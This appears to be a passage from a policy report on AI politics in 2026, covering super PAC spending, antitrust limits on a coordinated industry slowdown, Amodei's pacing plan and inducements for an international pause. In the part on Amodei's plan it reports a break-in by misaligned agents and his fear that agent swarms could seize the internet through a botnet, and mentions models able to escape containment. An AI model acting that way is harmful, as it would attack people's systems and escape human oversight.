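Each of the two main networks has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The table combines figures from Gage, NDTV Profit and others.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit |
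| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Total spending reported just after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future announced a much larger sum than its main committee reported raising. In April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee had raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the news site NOTUS, and another $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the quarterly filing by Leading the Future (2026). By 14 October its total was still only $75.98 million, according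 to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*, so it had raised about half a million dollars in the more than six months since that quarter ended. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans had given nearly all of that total. Affiliates and unpaid pledges may account for much of the rest of the $140 million.

The main committee had also transferred $47 million to other committees by that date. Adding these transfers to what those committees then spent on advertising counts the same money twice.

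Federal records of independent spending, meaning spending for or against a candidate without the campaign's involvement, show lower totals than the table. Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist committees together up to 6 November. The networks' own totals probably also include items such as gifts to outside committees and spending on state races. The October balances above don't cover the end of the campaign, because committees didn't have to report again until 3 December. By either count, the side that wanted more regulation spent more, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had described it in July as far behind in fundraising.

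Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action in February and later gave more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections. But between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC, as Axios reported. Even if none of that came from Anthropic, a large restricted gift can free other donations for election use. Earlier in the year, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* found that nobody had disclosed where the money for Public First's super PACs came from.

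Citation Needed, a project that tracks political influence, says Leading the Future's layers of committees and its nonprofit obscure the original source of its funds. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

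Donors on both sides have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, and its network argues that regulation protects established companies. Anthropic is one of those companies, and rules that it can afford to follow might burden smaller rivals more. Anthropic may also believe what it says about the danger of AI, and Andreessen Horowitz what it says about the benefits, but election filings don't show whether they do.

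### The Bores primary

Alex Bores wrote New York's AI law as a state assembly member, then ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and ynet reports that his pro-regulation supporters spent $19 million in total. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

He lost despite his supporters' funding advantage of about two to one, which is evidence against the idea that the better-funded side can buy a seat. It's harder to say whether the $8 million caused his loss, because nobody can observe the same primary without the advertisements, and spending on both sides may have cancelled out. Leading the Future did not gain a reliable ally. Hashim and Irwin report that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

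The attack hurt Leading the Future in other ways. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. A spokesperson for Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said Conway would not give again. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

A threat is meant to influence other legislators, though, so their behaviour is the better test of whether it works. Bores's case might deter a state legislator from writing an AI law, but Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote major AI laws in their states and won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Together, the three cases suggest that sponsoring regulation did not end careers in 2026, at least for Democrats.

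### Whether the money moved votes

Leading the Future's 41 winners are less impressive given the races it chose. Two of its early successes were in Texas primaries, where a candidate without a majority faces a run-off. Its Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Both won outright, so, as Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out, their races were never close. Money in such races goes to candidates who already have the votes, though it may still buy goodwill from a future member of Congress.

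The two networks largely stayed out of close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent money in three, the Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina, and its preferred candidate lost each one. It spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Miller and colleagues report that the network spent $4.8 million on her. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) had recorded $2.51 million in support for her by 1 December from just one of the network's committees.

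Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First's Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost. Gage names 13 candidates supported by one of the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future. Among them, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska backed by Public First. In one Florida district where the networks were on opposite sides, the Democrat, whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary, beat the Republican backed by Public First.

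The populist committees claimed a perfect record, as all 11 of their targets lost. These were ten different people, because both committees targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from their party, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the national swing are hard to separate. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California. The swing does not explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence that the money worked.

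Academic research gives more reason to doubt that advertising decides general elections. Steven Levitt (1994) compared US House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so their personal appeal changed little between contests. He found that an extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

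This fits Leading the Future's strategy. The network preferred primaries because it thought money there could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Its spending does not yet seem to have shaped those views much. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. It also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

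### The example of Fairshake

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic of the industry, and he lost. In July 2025, with votes from many Democrats, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

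People in politics took Brown's defeat as proof that Fairshake's spending worked, but Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so Brown might have lost anyway. The spending could still have influenced Congress, because a legislator who believes Fairshake ended Brown's career has a reason to avoid opposing it, whether or not that belief is true.

The method has since looked weaker. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than both AI networks combined. Miller and colleagues write that it "spent big and lost even bigger." Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning partly on unease about data centres.

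Cryptocurrency was also an easier subject than AI for this kind of spending. Few voters had firm views on how to regulate it, so a legislator could give the industry what it wanted with little risk of losing votes. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy or immigration, some of which didn't mention AI. Such advertisements can help a candidate win, but they don't make the industry's position more popular.

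### Data centres and exit polls

Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These votes come closer to a public decision on AI than any candidate's victory, and super PAC money does not explain them. The measures differed a good deal. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large operators that seek tax breaks. The Cato Institute, a research organisation that generally opposes regulation, notes in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio.

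People can oppose a local data centre without supporting a pause. Residents complain about electricity bills, noise and land, and a developer could satisfy many of them by building somewhere else. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia as one sign that this may already be happening. Local bans could slow the growth of compute in the United States, but a pause would need limits on total compute worldwide.

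In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, and voters could call any number of issues important. It also did not measure whether those voters would accept slower AI progress in return for safety. The poll and the ballot measures suggest that a politician who proposed a pause would find many voters who already distrust the industry. Advocates would still have to persuade them that a pause would address their worries.

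### Trading preemption for safety rules

One proposed bargain would give each network part of what it wants. Congress would override state AI laws and, in the same act, impose safety duties on frontier developers. These might include testing before release, outside audits and reports of serious incidents.

One argument for the trade is that neither side can get 60 senators alone. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that anyone serious about frontier safety should build "a broad coalition for action." The trade would give industry one set of rules instead of up to 50, and would give safety advocates duties that apply to every American developer, including those that might otherwise move to a state without such laws.

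A federal law could also help prepare for a pause. It could require the incident reports that the channel with China depends on. An agency that already inspected frontier developers would employ trained staff and hold legal powers that a pause would need.

However, supporters of state laws would be giving up existing rules for federal ones that might turn out weak. Preemption can take effect at once, while an agency may need years to write its regulations, and an unfriendly administration can choose not to enforce them. Fixing a weak law would again take 60 Senate votes. State laws also cover issues such as children's use of chatbots, so people who care about those issues could lose protections in exchange for frontier AI rules they never asked for.

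The election has changed what each side can demand. Hashim and Irwin argue that preemption without an equivalent federal standard is now untenable, because voters want regulation after the incidents of 2026. Democrats may therefore see no reason to offer the industry concessions, but they still lack 60 Senate votes and could face a veto. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is near will not want to wait for another election.

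Congress could narrow the bargain by overriding only state rules on frontier safety, and only while the federal rules remain in force. State laws on children or employment would stay in effect. The industry would gain less from this, so it might not support it. For advocates of a pause, the bargain's value depends largely on whether the federal law lets the government halt a training run. If the law only imposed reporting duties, the government would know more about a dangerous project but could not stop it.

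### Chip makers and exports to China

Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, had no PAC of its own in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. It has relied on direct access instead. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia announced that the government would allow the sales. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from them. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

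Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Lobbying may not have decided any of this, since the administration also wanted revenue and was in trade talks with China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that bans help Chinese chip makers grow. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on the grounds that the chips help China catch up. Each position suits the company's commercial interests, as Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

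The outcome affects how Washington could later press China to join a pause. If American companies are selling chips to China, Washington can threaten to stop the sales, but it cannot recall the chips already there, which would make a breakout faster. If it has banned the sales, it has little left to cut off, but it can offer to resume them. The tighter rules of 16 November 2026 moved the United States towards a ban. A revenue share has the opposite effect, because the government loses money when sales stop.

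Chip makers would have reason to lobby on the terms of a pause. The MIRI ceiling would sharply reduce demand for new AI chips in every country that joined. Plan A would cost chip makers much less because compute keeps growing under it, so they might oppose pauses in general but prefer Plan A if a pause became likely.

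## The companies' request for permission to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan for slowing down frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said within hours that they broadly agreed with him. The companies could not simply agree among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law treats an agreement among rivals to limit output much like price fixing. One step of the plan therefore depends on an antitrust waiver, which is legal permission for competitors to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid.

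*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had already singled out antitrust law as an obstacle to coordinated pauses. The paper proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and tell the others, who would pause related work until they had suitable precautions. The paper described versions that relied on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement.

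In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

### Amodei's three steps

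In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because the Hugging Face break-in showed how far misaligned agents would go. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he got from the incident to that forecast. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

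His first step is for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without the company editing them, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. They would also check whether the company was keeping its promises about pace, because rivals can't see this from outside.

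Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. The evaluators may also have less access than Amodei promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

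In the second step, the one that may need a waiver, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, says they might limit training compute, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also suggests checkpoints. If a model could escape from ordinary containment, for instance, its developer would have to get it certified before going further. He says that pacing does not mean halting training, but if rivals agreed to such checkpoints, they would have a coordinated pause for every model that failed.

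The third step is coordination with China. Amodei would accept an agreement only if the parties could verify it almost perfectly, or if it was so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He also wants tighter export controls, because he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. China's foreign ministry rejected the plan's attempt to hold back Chinese technology. From Beijing's perspective, China would have to fall further behind before discussing terms.

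Amodei preferred regulation to the waiver. He wrote that regulation would work best because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time to pass, so he wanted the companies to begin setting standards together in the meantime.

### What the other company heads accepted

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", which explains why it is safe to proceed, before any training run that it expected to raise capabilities sharply. Like Amodei, Altman said he did not mean that development should stop.

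Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators as long as no small group of companies controlled the system. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing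 down two days before the essay.

The company heads therefore agreed most clearly on evaluators, which need no waiver. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that, at the time, none of them had named a model that would be delayed as a result. Anthropic named one at the end of November, when it said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it had decided on alone.

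### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any good. For most others they apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

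Holland & Knight thinks that a court could treat a bare agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety purpose would probably not make it legal. Under the Sherman Act, a company can be fined up to $100 million and an individual imprisoned for up to ten years, though prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only against secret cartels. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

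The Supreme Court has rejected a safety defence before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering produced dangerous structures. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a court could not excuse a restraint because competition itself was harmful. Amodei makes the same kind of argument when he claims that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous.

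The car industry offers a closer precedent on slowing down innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They settled that year by promising not to restrain each other's work on it, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. Their alleged agreement kept dirtier cars on the market, whereas an AI pause is meant to make the product safer. A court might treat the two differently, but this hasn't been tested.

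Companies can usually share alignment research without much legal risk. They can also develop a common safety test, as long as each decides independently what to do with the result. A court would probably judge such a test under the rule of reason. The legal risk rises sharply if companies promise each other to stop at a certain score or not to train models above a certain size. Holland & Knight similarly distinguish joint investment in safety, with each company choosing its own timetable, from a collective promise to slow down.

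Uncertainty about the law can discourage even the safer forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, which submitted comments to the US antitrust agencies, cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models. It also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models.

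Companies can already get some antitrust protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for joint research and later extended to joint production and standards bodies. Courts judge a covered venture under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. If the members notify the government in time, anyone who wins a lawsuit against them recovers only actual losses, not three times as much. The Act could cover a joint laboratory for alignment research, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict the other research members may do, such as a promise not to train larger models.

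### The consumers' lawsuit

In September, four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paid subscriptions will improve more slowly because of it, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. The Sherman Act allows a company to slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have needed to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman may have strengthened the plaintiffs' case a little when an interviewer asked why he, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis did not get together in a room and agree, and he answered that he thought it would happen. ynet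 took this as a hint that private talks had begun.

The plaintiffs will also have to show harm, which is difficult while companies keep releasing models. It would be easier if the companies actually slowed down together.

### Five lawful routes

| Route | Who has to act | Does it bind unwilling developers? | Does it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses separately | The company | No | Yes, if there is no agreement behind it |
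| Agency guidance, or a letter about a specific plan | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No | No |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | No | It gives the companies a defence |
| A government order | An official with the legal power to issue it | Yes | Yes, for what the order requires |
| A new statute | Congress, and normally the president | Only if it imposes duties as well as a waiver | Yes, if it says so |

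Separate pauses are legally the simplest, and companies have already made some. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. But a company that pauses alone falls further behind its competitors every week, so such pauses tend to be short.

If a company describes its plan to the Justice Department in advance, the department can say whether it intends to sue. The FTC can give similar advice. In 2026 the two agencies were also consulting on new general guidance for cooperation between competitors. Lawfare argues that clearer guidance would make cautious companies more willing to cooperate on safety. But guidance could not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and a later administration could change it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers safe harbours created by regulators and by Congress.

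The Defense Production Act, a less obvious option, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to help with national defence, and gives companies that follow one a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Act might also cover an agreement on AI that threatens critical infrastructure, but only if the president chose to sponsor one.

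A government order avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey the law are not conspiring with each other. But the order needs a legal basis. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme, and the Supreme Court explained that informal approval is not enough. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That affected the sale of finished models, but a power to stop training might require a new law.

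Rivals may lawfully lobby together for such a law, even if it would limit competition among them. This gives the companies a reason to ask for regulation instead of a waiver. Neither would protect them abroad. An American waiver would not bind the European Commission, so a pause that affected European customers might need its approval too. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

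### The administration's answer

President Trump rejected the proposal on 14 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Vice-President JD Vance thought it odd that companies were begging for regulation, and he suspected "a Trojan horse." Critics outside the administration suspected that the largest companies wanted to write rules that would block smaller competitors, according to ynet.

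David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In his view, their companies have a "duopoly" on frontier AI and can slow its development without anyone's permission, CzechCrunch's *Je reálné zpomalení AI?* reports. He suggested that making their slowdown conditional on new rules for everyone could look like extortion.

Sacks is right about the law, and a true duopoly would make his advice easier to follow. Without promising anything, each company could slow a little, watch whether the other did the same, and speed up again if it did not. But Google and xAI are close enough behind to benefit from a slowdown, and so are smaller developers. One of them, the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that it was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The two leaders could therefore slow down without an agreement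 for several months before losing the lead, but probably not for the year or two that Amodei wants.

Trump's objection about China applies to any American slowdown, with or without a waiver. The AI Futures Project replies in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. The US would then lose less of its lead by slowing down, but China could still catch up.

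Two weeks after rejecting the proposal, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its oversight provisions resemble the evaluators in Amodei's first step, but it leaves out the limits on pace in his second. It also could not have included a waiver, because the president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary agreement.

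PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse."

By the end of November Amodei was asking mainly for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but the law he outlines could impose one on a particular developer. The government could block a company from training or using a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).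 Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap between 14 days and 60 is a rough measure of how much more restraint a company will support when the rule also binds its rivals.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. These conditions would make it harder to trade a federal safety law for the preemption of state laws that much of the industry wants.

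### Whether a freeze protects the leaders

Smaller developers think a slowdown would help the companies that proposed it. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model at the start would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would protect the lead of the few companies that already have the most compute, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warned that companies shut out by such a slowdown can only sell themselves to a leading company or close.

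Il Foglio describes a related strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs. A company accepts a burden it can afford, then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which a small developer could not match. The magazine also notes that METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as a possible evaluator, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's founders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

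Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the company has sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He meant that no company would lose by being careful, but a smaller competitor could read this as a promise that the leaders would stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks the industry should not regulate itself.

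A pause does not have to protect the leaders, though. If every company must stop where it is, a developer six months behind stays six months behind until the pause ends. If the rule instead caps models at the level of the best current one, the leaders stop at once, but the follower can keep going and, at its present speed, catches up in six months. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres but lose their technical lead.

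A limit on using AI to improve AI might also help the followers. The leaders have the best models for that work, so without a limit their advantage could grow with each generation. This argument is the best reply to Bellamy and Frosst, but it works only if the rules exempt developers well below the frontier.

Several terms would meet much of the smaller companies' complaint:

- The limit is a common ceiling, with few duties for developers far below it.
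- A public body sets the ceiling and chooses the evaluators, and the largest companies pay most of the cost.
- The companies share safety findings with everyone and do not discuss prices, customers or product plans.
- The leaders may not buy struggling competitors during the pause.
- The waiver covers only what the pause requires and expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it.

Companies that publish their models for anyone to download would still have a grievance. A cautious government might stop them at a lower level than companies that keep their models on their own servers, because nobody can recall a published model. A fixed expiry date on the waiver would protect competitors better than it would protect the public, because the waiver might lapse before the safety work was finished.

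### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have agreed to stop potentially dangerous research before, without a waiver or a law. In July 1974 eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The researchers asked only for caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

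The moratorium lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still prohibited a few of the most dangerous ones.

Enforcement began in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, turned the approach into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It later applied them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took its money for such research. Scientists who broke the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval. Private companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines. In 1977 and 1978 Congress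 considered bills to cover companies too, but passed none.

Berg and his colleagues had a much easier task than Amodei. They wanted to postpone a few well-defined experiments for some months, and most of the people affected were academics who could work on something else in the meantime. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but no company was yet selling a product made with it. A frontier developer that stops training has to worry about investors and competitors, and the pause might last years.

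The NIH could also enforce its rules because laboratories needed its grants. Frontier developers raise most of their money privately, so an American agency would have little influence over them if it threatened to withdraw research funding. They depend more on chips, electricity and large customers, including the government itself, so putting conditions on their access to those would be closer to what the NIH did.

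## What could be offered to states that join

A coalition that wants other states to join a pause could offer them a share of what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines AI benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. A country with frontier developers could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Many supporters want this, with or without a pause, to reduce poverty or to let poorer countries shape the technology themselves. But Dennis and colleagues add that countries could be required to follow safety rules to receive the benefits, which would make the benefits an inducement.

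### What the plans offer

Scher and colleagues say that states joining the MIRI agreement would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A member could run existing models on monitored chips and keep developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A state that stayed outside would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Much of the offer is therefore access that members would otherwise lose, so the coalition gives up little by making it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, with sanctions for any that the benefits don't persuade.

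The Plan A scenario is more generous. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his summary, other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth that AI generates, but get little or no vote. He calls this "a nice gesture" because he thinks no other country can do much with AI anyway.

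Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives more weight to countries other than the United States and China. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he proposes that Washington and Beijing consult these countries from the start, since many will build AI and they host large parts of the chip supply chain. If he is right, some of them can ask for substantial benefits in return for joining.

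The main inducement for China under Plan A is knowledge. Every frontier developer would publish its model designs and training methods, so Chinese companies, and later companies elsewhere, could catch up by reading them. Developers would keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. Kokotajlo calls this sharing a serious concession to China. In exchange, the agreement would lock in an American lead in compute.

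Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that would attract Beijing. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo has no strong opinion about the exact terms and would let negotiators add and remove concessions until both sides could accept the deal. Most treaties are made this way, but it only works if some set of terms is acceptable to both sides. Kokotajlo himself thinks China's leaders probably won't want a deal while they expect to win in the long run.

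In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less demanding treaty. Members would accept strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if it found the risk unacceptable. Most states have no project that large, so they would give up nothing when they signed and shouldn't need much payment to join. They would face a real loss later, if the institutes told them to stop a promising project, so part of any payment should still be unpaid at that point.

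### Seven inducements compared

| Inducement | Who pays | Who gains most | Can members withdraw it from a cheat? | Does it speed up AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for running permitted models | Members with chips or money to spare | States with few data centres | Easily if the chips are abroad, with difficulty if they are on the cheat's territory | Yes, if the recipient escapes monitoring |
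| Access to models | Developers, or governments that subsidise them | States without a frontier developer | Yes, at once, unless the weights are public | Somewhat, if the models help with AI research |
| Shared revenue | Shareholders or taxpayers | Poorer states | Only the payments still to come | Only if the recipient spends it on AI |
| A joint safety laboratory | Richer members | States with researchers but little compute | The seat, but not the knowledge | Yes, if it builds frontier models |
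| Market access | Competing producers in the importing country | Large exporters, including China | Yes, by restoring tariffs | Little, unless it covers chips |
| Help with verification costs | Richer members | States with data centres and small budgets | Yes, but inspectors would then see less | No |
| Security guarantees | The state that gives the guarantee | States with dangerous neighbours | Yes, though other allies may lose confidence | Little |

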